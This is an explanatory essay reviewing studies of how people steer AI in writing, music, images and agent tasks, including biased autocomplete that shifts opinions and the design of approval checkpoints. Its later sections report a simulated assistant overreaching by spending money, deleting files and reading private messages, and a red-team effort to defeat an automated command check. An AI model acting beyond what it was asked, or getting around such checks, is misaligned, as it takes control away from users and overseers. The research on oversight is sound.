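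The bias was deliberately strong, with 86% of the assistant's full sentences taking the intended side. An ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect. Participants took the survey in the same session, so we don't know how long the change in opinion lasted.

A follow-up study was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it included over 2,500 people in two experiments, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a 5-point scale, and those who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots didn't prevent this. The follow-up extends the earlier result to new topics, but it isn't an independent check because Mor Naaman of Cornell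 worked on both studies.

Even single-word suggestions can influence what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-level suggestions, describes earlier work by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive. It also cites research suggesting that longer suggestions sway opinions more. Making suggestions smaller may therefore reduce their influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the writer steers the text.

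### How small choices add up

Suppose Nora is writing a ten-sentence toast for Daniel's party. Left alone, she would make half the sentences affectionate and half teasing. Her assistant suggests only affectionate ones, and she accepts a suggestion only if it is true. Let *a* be the share of sentences she accepts, *s* the share of suggestions that are affectionate, and *w* the share of her own sentences that are:

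affectionate share = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

If she accepts four sentences and writes the other six as she normally would, the share of affectionate sentences is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Her toast then has seven affectionate sentences instead of five, and she never writes two of the jokes she otherwise would have. On average, each suggestion she accepts adds only half an affectionate sentence, which is hardly worth objecting to. Her power to reject suggestions doesn't prevent the drift, because everything she accepts is true.

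*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, based on interviews with 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say, so they asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another noticed that they were drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because "I can always change it".

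People often kept the suggested idea when they edited a suggestion. One participant deleted "overall" from the claim that "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept its subject. Rejected suggestions could also influence the text, since some people wrote counterarguments on topics the assistant had raised.

Bhat and colleagues then reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median person with an assistant took 28 of 112 words from it and finished about 10% sooner than the median person without one. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. In Nora's case, *w* would rise too, so the formula understates the drift.

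Those two ratios exaggerate the assistant's influence, though, because the assistant continued what people had already begun. Someone writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and still shows an influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone.

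To explain why opinions change, Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, in which people are more convinced by arguments they develop themselves. One participant accepted two generic sentences and then added personal experience to support them. If this explanation is right, feeling free to refuse suggestions strengthens the effect, because people treat the resulting argument as their own. The interviews fit the explanation but don't test it. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

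### Who set the goals?

If an assistant can supply the topics while the person types the sentences, counting words is a poor way to measure who shaped a text. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, try to trace the goals instead. Their system, CoTrace, uses language models to divide a conversation into desired outcomes, such as an essay, and requirements, which are the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. It also divides each message into actions and labels each as shaping the goals, carrying them out or neither. It then estimates how much each action *a* influenced each requirement *r*, written *I*(*a* → *r*). A participant's contribution in a given role is the sum over that participant's actions in the role:

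contribution to *r* = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*)

This gives credit for indirect influence. If the model drafts an essay and the user then asks for a shorter introduction, the request is the user's, but the draft helped prompt it. In manual checks, the system's labels were over 90% accurate.

A CoTrace analysis covered 638 publicly shared conversations, including 293 about writing. Across writing, planning, programming and data analysis, the models did 11 to 26% of the goal-shaping and nearly all of the execution. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed more of the specific requirements. Those contributions could still matter a great deal in an essay, where the choice of examples may determine what the reader takes away.

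The researchers also ran simulations in which models played both the user and the assistant. When the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool, it introduced 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% when it could act without one. This complicates the case for small steps, because a pause lets the assistant propose things as well as letting the person object. When the simulated user gave vague instructions, the assistant's share rose from 31% to 70%. Real people may resist proposals that a simulated user accepts. The number of requirements was also almost unrelated to the quality of the output.

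Ten people also reviewed CoTrace's analysis of their own trip-planning conversations. Their rating of their share of the execution fell by 1.8 points on a 5-point scale, but their rating of their part in shaping the goals rose by 0.2 on average, with individual ratings moving in both directions. This is therefore little evidence that people generally overestimate how far they set the goals. Nine of the ten did notice something new. The paper's title comes from a participant who approved of the final plan but hadn't made the "micro decisions" in it.

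### Sliders against more prompting

Perhaps people would steer better if they had finer controls than a text box. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, tested this with sliders for writing style. Their software generates 30 responses to a prompt, records the model's internal activity for each, and finds up to three directions in which that activity varies most. A second model gives each direction a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". When the user moves slider *k* to a setting α*ₖ*, the software adds the corresponding direction *vₖ* to the model's internal state *h* as it writes each token:

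*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ (α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …)

Sixteen people revised the same five drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| | Sliders | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Median revisions per task | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Median effort (out of 7) | 2 | 6 |
| Median perceived success (out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control | 9 | 7 |
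| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The sliders made each revision easier but didn't make people feel more successful or clearly increase their sense of control. People who preferred prompts liked being able to say exactly what they wanted. The sliders condition was somewhat artificial because the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders, although the full system also accepts prompts. A stronger model might also have needed fewer rounds of prompting.

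The sliders give finer control, but each one affects the whole draft, so someone who wants a warmer last line may get a warmer opening as well. Participants gave the sliders a lukewarm median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for changing only what their labels described.

All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to request those changes in a prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu interpret this as people recognising preferences they couldn't easily put into words. One participant liked a slider called "Dissonance" for a description of a storm, but hadn't been able to name that quality beforehand. People might also adopt a preference because the software offers it, as writers in the social media experiment adopted topics, and the ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

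In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, only the participants judged whether either method gave them what they wanted. Before seeing the sliders, participants had stated what they wanted to change, so outside judges could have compared the final drafts with those statements.

### Ownership of AI-assisted text

People usually feel less ownership of a text as the model writes more of it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites research that found people felt more ownership the more of the text they wrote. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people felt most ownership when they wrote without AI, though personalised suggestions reduced the loss.

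Typing the words is only part of what makes people feel that a text is theirs. Some participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) described ownership as seeing their own ideas in the text, and others as having done the writing themselves. People using *PeerPen* (2026), a tool for writing supportive messages to others online, kept more of a sense of ownership when the intent was theirs and they decided where the AI contributed. According to *AnchoredAI* (2025), Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, until the prompt was nearly as long as the story it produced. So a person who specifies every point of an essay can feel that it is hers even if the model writes the sentences.

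The answer also depends on how researchers ask about ownership. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested obstacles that discourage people from just taking a chatbot's answer. One obstacle, Write by Yourself, raised ownership ratings by 2.71 points on a 5-point scale, while another, User Echo, raised them by 1.04. But User Echo came second when participants named the interface that gave them the greatest sense of ownership.

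People who didn't write the text also disagree about how AI help should affect credit. Kim, Mindel and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess students' work with the help of CoTrace. Both saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but on one assignment, one grader gave a score of 0 and the other kept the original 100.

None of these ratings shows who steered the text, since someone who types three-quarters of an essay may feel it is hers even if the assistant suggested most of the topics.

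### The three tests applied to writing

Researchers have often measured *felt control*, which by definition rests on self-report. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* said short suggestions helped them feel in control because they had to do more of the writing themselves. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), the most common reason people gave for feeling in control of their writing process was that they could edit. Bhat and colleagues' participants, including some whose essays had moved away from their original plan, gave similar reasons.

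*Error catching* has been studied much less. Dhillon and colleagues found no reliable difference in spelling errors between the sizes of suggestion, but spelling isn't a careful reader's main worry. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used a better design, showing students eight suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. However, a configuration fault stopped students in the ordinary accept-or-reject group from selecting several suggestions, so the researchers couldn't analyse which ones that group would have accepted. Attention may fade here as it does with permission prompts. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants read the first four suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and began accepting text before reading to the end of the sentence.

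The best measurements of steering are of the assistant's influence on the text. Jakesch and colleagues randomly varied the assistant's position, and independent judges found that the text changed with it. CoTrace also goes beyond self-report by estimating who introduced each requirement, but it doesn't show what would have happened if that person had wanted something else. In the Jakesch experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so their own views still mattered. But the researchers inferred those views from a question they asked after the writing task, when the assistant might already have changed people's answers.

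A direct test would assign writers a position to argue and, separately, an assistant that leaned toward one side. The assistant would suggest phrases to some writers, sentences to others, paragraphs to a third group and a full draft to a fourth. Judges who knew neither assignment would score the position each finished text took. If small suggestions protect the writer's control, the writer's assigned position should predict those scores better in the phrase group than in the full-draft group, and the assistant's position should predict them less well.

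## Music and images: editing parts compared with generating again

People who build music with AI part by part feel much more in control than people who choose among finished phrases. In one experiment, listeners also thought the music built this way fitted the brief slightly better. With pictures, researchers can test control more strictly by asking people to reproduce a target picture. Choosing among variations of the current picture worked better than rewriting the prompt, which brought people only a little closer to the target.

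### One voice at a time

Some early music generators filled in everything at once. *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) describes 11 people with little composing experience using a system that wrote four-part harmony around whatever notes they entered. One person heard that something was off but couldn't tell which note caused it. Another wrote a dark, suspenseful phrase, and the AI turned it into music for "an upscale restaurant".

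The researchers then built Cococo, an editor for two-bar pieces in four voices. The user marks which voices and which stretch of time the AI should fill, then listens to several alternatives in context before keeping one. Sliders ask for music that is happier or sadder, more conventional or more surprising, or closer to an example. The happy–sad slider changes how likely the model is to choose each note:

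adjusted probability ∝ model's probability × slider's weight

Suppose the model gives E a 60% chance, E flat 30% and all other notes 10% combined, and moving the slider towards "sad" triples the weight of E flat. The chance of E flat rises to 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 56%. E flat is now the most likely note, but the surrounding music still influences the choice.

In the main experiment, 21 novices spent 15 minutes writing a piece with Cococo and 15 minutes writing one with a conventional interface, each time trying to match the mood of a picture. On average, they rated Cococo 5.9 out of 7 for control and the conventional interface 3.5. With Cococo, they also felt more ownership of the music (5.2 against 3.8) and felt better able to express their goals (5.5 against 3.8). No listeners or experts judged the music, so these ratings don't show whether the Cococo pieces matched the pictures any better.

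The experiment also didn't compare editing parts with regenerating the whole. The conventional interface let people erase any region and have the AI fill it again, so both tools allowed local edits. Cococo mainly gave people more control before the AI wrote anything. Because it added several features at once, we can't tell which mattered.

The interviews contain some hints about catching errors. People who had built a piece voice by voice said they could tell which voice was causing a problem. But some hesitated to change one part in case they would "mess the whole thing up", much like the people who tested the PISTA prototype. Others used the "surprising" slider to get shorter, faster notes, which it didn't reliably produce. Some people blamed the notes they had written themselves when the results disappointed them.

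### What listeners heard

In a follow-up, *Expressive Communication*, Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) added the listeners that the earlier study lacked. The researchers asked 26 people to each express a picture card with three keywords in about 15 seconds of piano music. Each person did this twice with the same model. With one interface, they requested batches of ten random complete phrases and picked the best. With the other, they chose a five-second opening from ten options, then a middle and an ending from five options each, and could ask for changes such as a lower pitch or a faster tempo.

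| Composers' average rating | Built in three parts | Chosen whole |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Ownership | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Expresses the card | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Musical coherence | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Only the differences in control and ownership were statistically significant. If the researchers had stopped there, their results would have resembled those of the spreadsheet experiments, in which people felt more in control but their work did not clearly improve.

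But 20 outside listeners heard each composer's two pieces and said which better evoked the card. On a scale where 1 meant a weak preference and 2 a strong one, they favoured the pieces built in parts by an average of 0.31. The composers may have missed an improvement that listeners could hear. The study comes close to a proper test of steering, because the researchers assigned the goals and other people judged the results.

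The preference is small and less certain than the reported p-value suggests. That value makes sense only if the researchers treated all 520 ratings as independent, although there were just 26 pairs of pieces. They also report that the pieces built in parts sounded more musical, but the average they print has a minus sign, which on their scale would mean the opposite. The interface for building in parts also had the controls for pitch and tempo, and those controls may explain much of the preference.

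Building the music in parts helped with the fear and conflict cards, but for sadness and curiosity it was no better than picking a random phrase. The model tended to write steady, coherent music, so a composer who wanted something menacing had to work against that tendency.

Louie and colleagues also compared two models, both with the whole-phrase interface. Listeners preferred pieces made with the better model by 0.24, nearly as much as they preferred pieces built in parts, but the composers' ratings of control rose only from 2.3 to 2.6. A better model can therefore help people get closer to their goal without making them feel much more in control.

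### From two bars to a whole song

The section editors from Suno, ElevenLabs and Google have since brought features like Cococo's to ordinary users, but the technical problem is different. Cococo worked with written notes, so it could replace the bass line without touching the soprano. A song generator produces audio in which the singer and guitar are mixed together. To change only the guitar, the software has to separate the recording into *stems* (one track for each voice or instrument) or generate each stem separately from the start.

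The older results suggest that section editing will be most useful when people want something the model doesn't usually produce. A song generator can probably produce a warm birthday song for Daniel on almost any attempt, so Nora gains little from steering it. If she wants a dry, slightly cruel song and the model keeps making it sentimental, choosing and correcting each section should help her more. A modern version of the 2021 experiment could test this by giving people unusual briefs and having listeners judge the songs without knowing which tool made each one.

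More automation may also affect experienced musicians differently from novices. Wang and Pushkarna report that in He's 2026 study of music-making with generative AI, automated help lowered creators' sense of ownership, particularly among experienced creators. Louie and colleagues recruited people from a range of jobs instead of working composers for both of their experiments, so the ratings might not apply to professionals.

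### Redrawing the picture or part of it

Suppose Nora generates a cover picture for the song, showing Daniel holding a cake beside a smoking oven. Everything is right except that the cake says 50. If she adds "the cake says 40" to her prompt and runs it again, the model starts from new random noise, and Daniel may have a different face and be in a different kitchen. Reusing the same starting noise can preserve some of the picture, but the new words can still affect any part of it.

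*Inpainting* limits the change to one region. Nora paints over the number with a brush, which creates a mask, and types what she wants there. In one common method, the software adds noise to the picture and removes it again over many rounds. After each round, it keeps the model's new version inside the mask and restores the original outside it:

next image = *M* × (model's version) + (1 − *M*) × (original with matching noise)

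Here *M* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The model gets the surroundings as input in every round, so it can match the new digits to the icing and the light. The added noise is gone by the last round, and the software can copy the original pixels back outside the mask to make sure that area is unchanged.

This guarantee also preserves details that should change with the edit. If Nora replaces the cake with a much taller one, the old cake's shadow will stay on the table unless she masks that too. To move the cake, she has to mask both the old place and the new one.

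Conditioning on a sketch or pose fixes the layout instead of the pixels. Nora draws a rough outline of Daniel, an oven and a cake, or supplies a stick figure showing where his joints should be. A second network takes the drawing as input and guides the image model as it removes noise, so shapes form along her lines. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) describes a drawing tool that uses one such network, ControlNet-Scribble. If Nora generates again with the same sketch, Daniel's face and the kitchen tiles may change, but he should still stand to the left of the oven.

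Many newer models take a picture and an instruction such as "change the number to 40", and generate a complete new picture. This is easier than painting a mask, but nothing forces the model to keep the rest of the picture unchanged. *VINCIE* (2025) reports that over three successive edits, a score for visual consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.67 for GPT Image 1 and from 0.83 to 0.70 for Qwen-Image-Edit, while their scores for following the instructions hardly changed. A user who checks only whether each request succeeded could therefore miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture. *ACEdit* (2026) uses chains of ten edits because three to five are too few for these changes to build up.

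### Copying a target

When Nora says she is happy with a picture, we can't tell whether she got what she wanted or came to like what she got. A known target avoids this problem. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed people a picture and gave them five prompts to reproduce it. The target came from the same model they were using, so the model was capable of making it. This matters because disappointment can have two causes:

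best imaginable result − actual result = producibility gap + steerability gap

The *producibility gap* is how far the best output the model could make falls short of what the person wants. The *steerability gap* is how far the output the person actually gets falls short of that best output. When the target was generated by the same model, the producibility gap is zero.

The experiment covered ten image models and 554 targets. Other people judged that, if they had wanted the target, they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

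Even some of that improvement was luck. People's best attempt scored 23% higher than their first on a computer measure of similarity to the target. Vafa and colleagues then asked a language model to rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. These blind rewrites achieved 52% of the person's improvement with the same number of tries, and 87% with 20 tries. A large part of what feels like learning to control the images may therefore come from making more pictures and noticing a good one.

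In a second experiment, 500 people used an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some revised their prompts as before. Others wrote one prompt and then, in each round, chose between their current picture and two variations of it. A third group did the same, but software trained on simulated users set the size of the variations. The targets were either ordinary pictures or abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words.

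| Method | Gain in similarity, ordinary pictures | Gain in similarity, tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing trained variations | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Choosing among trained variations improved results more than twice as much as rewriting prompts did. With random variations, the advantage was only 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

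The comparison also favours the groups that chose between pictures. They saw two new pictures per round instead of one, and could keep their current picture if neither was better. The prompt writers' fifth picture counted even if their third had been closer. A fairer test would let them submit their best attempt.

Still, this is better evidence of steering than a rating of felt control. It supports making small changes to an existing picture over describing the whole picture again. It doesn't show how well inpainting or sketching would have worked, since Vafa and colleagues tested neither. Each variation could alter any part of the picture, so Nora might have had to give up a good face to get a better cake.

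### Drawing an arrow instead of describing it

Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, did include inpainting. They gave 30 designers and design students a starting picture and a target picture that differed from it in seven ways, such as an object that had moved, grown or turned. Each participant worked in three ways: with typed prompts and an inpainting brush, with pen marks drawn on the picture, and with both methods together.

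Participants found pen marks clearer than text for changing size and position, and made spatial changes faster with them. One said that describing which way a figure should look "is harder than just drawing an arrow". Text worked better for naming things. Another participant said she would type "golden retriever" because the AI could show what one looks like better than she could draw it. Combining pen and text got the highest ratings overall.

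Drawing seems to have helped people communicate even though a language model turned their pen marks into a written description of the change for the image model. The ratings measure how well people felt they could express each change. Since every participant had a target, independent judges could also score how closely the final pictures matched it, which would show whether clearer requests produced closer copies.

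Sketches also have limits. In *When Drawing Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge rated how closely generated designs matched what participants said they had intended. Designs based on a sketch alone got a median of 2 out of 7, while those based on a sketch and spoken comments got 7. The comparison may favor speech, because participants also stated their intentions in words. But a sketch of a chair can't easily show that the chair should be soft or that it folds.

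*Subjective Camera 1.0* (2025) also used a known target. People judged which reconstruction of a scene looked more like a reference image. The sketch-guided version had no statistically significant advantage over one of the text-based methods. Some people were drawn to the text-based pictures by realistic details the model had invented. A person choosing between two takes could make the same mistake and pick the more polished one over the one closer to her idea.

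### Twenty-seven proposals accepted at once

In animation, a person can check both what moves and how it moves. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) describe a tool that animates a drawing from a caption. It first proposes which pen strokes belong to each object, such as a bird or a branch. Once the user approves the objects, it proposes a path for each one. At either step, the user can accept the proposal, repair it by hand or ask for another. The tool renders the animation only after the user has approved both the objects and their paths.

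Eight people aged 20 to 25 each made two animations with AI proposals and two by specifying the objects and paths themselves. With the proposals, the median time fell from 233 seconds to 72, and the median rating for control rose from 5.5 to 6 out of 7.

| First response | Objects | Motion paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Repaired by hand | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Asked for another | 0 | 3 | 3 |

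Participants therefore accepted 84% of proposals immediately. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, the rate alone doesn't show how well people were checking. They would have intervened about five times in 32 whether 16% of proposals were faulty and they caught every fault, or half were faulty and they caught 31%.

Four of the five interventions concerned motion paths, but this is weak evidence that people looked closely and objected where the AI was weakest. If both kinds of proposal were equally likely to prompt an intervention, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The time people took is also inconclusive, because the median of 37 seconds for paths they accepted at once probably includes waiting for the AI to draw them.

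The interviews help more. Some participants said they accepted a path because it matched what they had pictured. Others knew it was slightly off but didn't think a correction was worth the wait, or expected the rendering to smooth it out. A few liked an unexpected movement better than their own idea. All of these participants had looked at the proposal before accepting it, unlike people who reflexively click through a permission prompt. But people who clicked quickly may also say afterwards that the proposal seemed fine.

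The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by planting errors. For example, they could give the sun the bird's flight path in a few proposals and count how many people accept it. Independent judges could also rate how well the accepted paths match the captions from the assigned tasks.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no one-shot version of the same AI for comparison. Their experiment shows that reviewing proposals is faster than doing the work by hand, but it can't show whether the two checkpoints improved the animations.

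### Correcting the AI's assumptions first

Wang and Pushkarna's Proactive Co-Creator lets the user correct a graph of the AI's assumptions before the AI generates anything. A setting controls how freely the system fills gaps. For a prompt about a cat's party, the medium setting might add a table and the high setting a disco ball. The user can also change the lighting or camera angle, then compare the original prompt with the revised one. In Nora's case, the graph might show that the system has assumed a birthday cake with 50 on it, and she could correct the number before the system generates the picture.

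Wang and Pushkarna tried the system with eight people from their own institution, most of whom worked in AI research or engineering. After a 10-minute demonstration and 30 minutes of use, participants rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning unchanged.

| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.1 |
| Control | 3.9 |
| Ownership | 3.2 |
| Authorship | 2.8 |

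All eight participants said the clarifying questions, the most consistently popular feature, gave them more agency than their usual tools. One designer said the questions showed him things he had not thought through. Four participants said the graph gave them more agency and two said it gave them less. One found that its structure didn't match how he was thinking.

Participants were more divided about ownership. Half felt a strong sense of it, but one who had picked from options at every stage was unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. That is a serious problem for a method meant to keep the AI from anchoring people. A list of three to five possible answers can also anchor someone, even if it appears before the picture.

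Everyone in the study used the new system and compared it with other tools from memory. Wang and Pushkarna describe the results as exploratory and call for controlled experiments. Nobody tested whether the finished pictures came closer to what people wanted. Researchers could test this with Vafa and colleagues' method, by giving everyone a target picture and letting some people correct the system's assumptions while others revise their prompts.

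Even a perfect set of corrections would solve only part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had people judge whether a user's first prompt better described the target or the picture the model made from it. In 54% of cases, it better described the target. Those users had already explained what they wanted reasonably well, but the model had drawn something else.

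## Where checkpoints should stand and how many there should be

Two experiments from August 2026 got very different results when people checked an AI agent's actions. In one, testers hired by Anthropic stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. A checkpoint before every action could prevent a lot of harm if 60% is typical, but it mostly wastes time if 13.6% is. The differences between the experiments give some idea of when a checkpoint is likely to work.

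### An assistant that does too much

Yan's analysis covered 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language.

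One group had to allow or deny all 18 actions. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first, or ban that kind of action.

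| | Asked every time | Asked when the model was unsure | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Seconds spent on rules and prompts | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote rules stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writers and the group with the model was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported having a lot of control.

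The rules protected people less mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically. If the rule-writers had answered their prompts as strictly as the people who were asked every time, they would have stopped about 61% of the overreach.

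We can't tell from Yan's experiment why the rule-writers were more lenient. Selection may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, since the people who objected most to an action may have already banned it and left more permissive people to answer the prompts. Even if everyone who never saw a prompt for an action would have refused it, the rule-writers would still have approved 133 of 245 overreaching actions, or 54%, compared with 40% among people who were asked every time. They may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample.

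Narrower rules might settle more decisions. Banning all spending would have blocked the airport ride the user needed, so asking first was sensible there. But 23 of 35 people still chose to be asked about reading private information, where every attempt was overreach. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, software could offer a specific rule, such as always allowing messages to one person.

Rules also depend on software that recognises what an action does. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

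### Why one group stopped 60% and another 14%

| | Yan, asked every time | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| Earlier prompts | 17 at most | 50 or more for some testers |
| What the prompt showed | A plain description | A command |
| Participants' task | Supervising an assistant | Taking part in a coding study |
| Bad requests stopped | 60% | 13.6% |

The number of earlier prompts can't explain most of this gap, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. How rarely problems appear may matter more, since Yan's participants saw overreach often enough to learn to expect it, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command.

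The harm was also easier to see in Yan's experiment. Anyone can understand "Post publicly that you're going traveling", but a person has to read a shell command closely to see what it would destroy. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the prompts interrupted the coding testers' other work.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, though. Buying a lounge pass may be overreach, but the person might be happy to have one. Of the 34 people who answered every prompt, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is hardly a failure of attention. If that call is excluded, the group stopped 68% of the overreach.

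Questions that Yan asked before the simulated day give a better sign of lapses. The rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some rule-writers may have had good reasons to change their minds.

Neither experiment put people's own money or files at risk. Researchers could learn which differences matter by changing one at a time, such as by repeating Yan's simulated day with one case of overreach instead of seven.

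### A simple model of checkpoint frequency

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of how many errors real agents make. An agent takes *n* actions and asks for approval before each. Every action has a chance *p* of being a harmful error, and after *k* earlier prompts the person catches an error with probability *c*(*k*). The expected number of errors that survive is the sum over all the prompts:

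surviving errors = Σ *p* × (1 − *c*(*k*)), for *k* = 0 to *n* − 1

Suppose there are 100 actions and 1% are errors, so we expect one error. Assume that the person catches 17% of errors during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the last 50. These are the rates Anthropic published for early and late prompts, although the real decline is probably gradual. Then:

50 × 0.01 × 0.83 + 50 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.89

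After 100 prompts, 89% of the expected harm remains.

Now suppose an automated filter checks every action and asks the person only about those it flags. Assume it flags 89% of errors, as Anthropic's check did in the experiment, and 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did among the company's staff. The person gets about 1.3 prompts instead of 100. She answers them early in the session, so assume she catches 17% of the errors she sees. She never sees the 11% that the filter misses:

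0.11 + 0.89 × 0.83 = 0.85

This saves her almost all the prompts but prevents hardly any more errors, because the filter finds most of the errors and she approves them anyway.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 100 | 0.89 |
| Filter asks a person who catches 17% | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| Filter asks a person who catches 60% | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| Filter blocks without asking | 0 | 0.11 |

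The value of fewer prompts therefore depends on whether people examine each one more carefully. They might, since about two-thirds of the flagged actions in this example are real errors, and people are better at spotting things that are common. But in Yan's study, people who saw only the ten actions the model passed on, seven of which were overreach, approved slightly more of the overreach than people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

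The share of flagged actions that are harmful also depends on *p*. If only one action in 2,000 is harmful, the filter prompts the user about once every 225 actions, and nine out of ten prompts are false alarms. A user who learns this may start clicking through the rare prompts too.

The table shows the fewest errors when the filter blocks actions by itself, but somebody still has to deal with the filter's mistakes. When Anthropic's check blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

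The 11% miss rate also applies only to the commands in that experiment. The safety company Apollo Research built a set of attacks to defeat the check, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes.

### The cost of finding an error late

Some errors do no lasting harm but spoil the work that follows. Suppose a person checks the work every *m* steps, each check takes *t* minutes, and redoing a step takes *w* minutes. If she catches every error at the next checkpoint, she has to redo about half the steps since the last one. Her expected cost per step, in minutes, is:

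*t* ÷ *m* + *p* × *w* × *m* ÷ 2

Checking less often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when

*m* = √(2*t* ÷ (*p* × *w*))

With a two-minute check, a 1% error rate per step and one minute to redo a step, the best gap between checks is 20 steps. Over 100 steps, a user would then spend about 10 minutes checking and 10 minutes redoing work. Checking every step would take over 200 minutes, and checking only at the end would take about 52.

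If she notices only half the errors at each checkpoint, some will spoil much more work before she finds them, so the best gap between checkpoints falls to about 12 steps. This figure assumes that she has a fresh chance of noticing an old error at each checkpoint, and that more frequent checks don't make her less attentive. If either assumption is wrong, adding checkpoints may help much less than the formula suggests.

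The formula also assumes that Nora can redo the work. Suppose her agent is organising Daniel's party. If it puts the guests in the wrong order in a spreadsheet, she can sort them later. If it emails 40 people the wrong date, redoing the step won't unsend the invitations. She needs a checkpoint before the email goes out, even if she checked the agent's work two minutes earlier. The choice of venue should also have its own checkpoint because the catering, travel directions and seating depend on it.

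### Plans that look right

Plan approval puts a checkpoint before all of this work. Claude Code's users often reject plans, but a plan can look sensible and still be wrong.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. An agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

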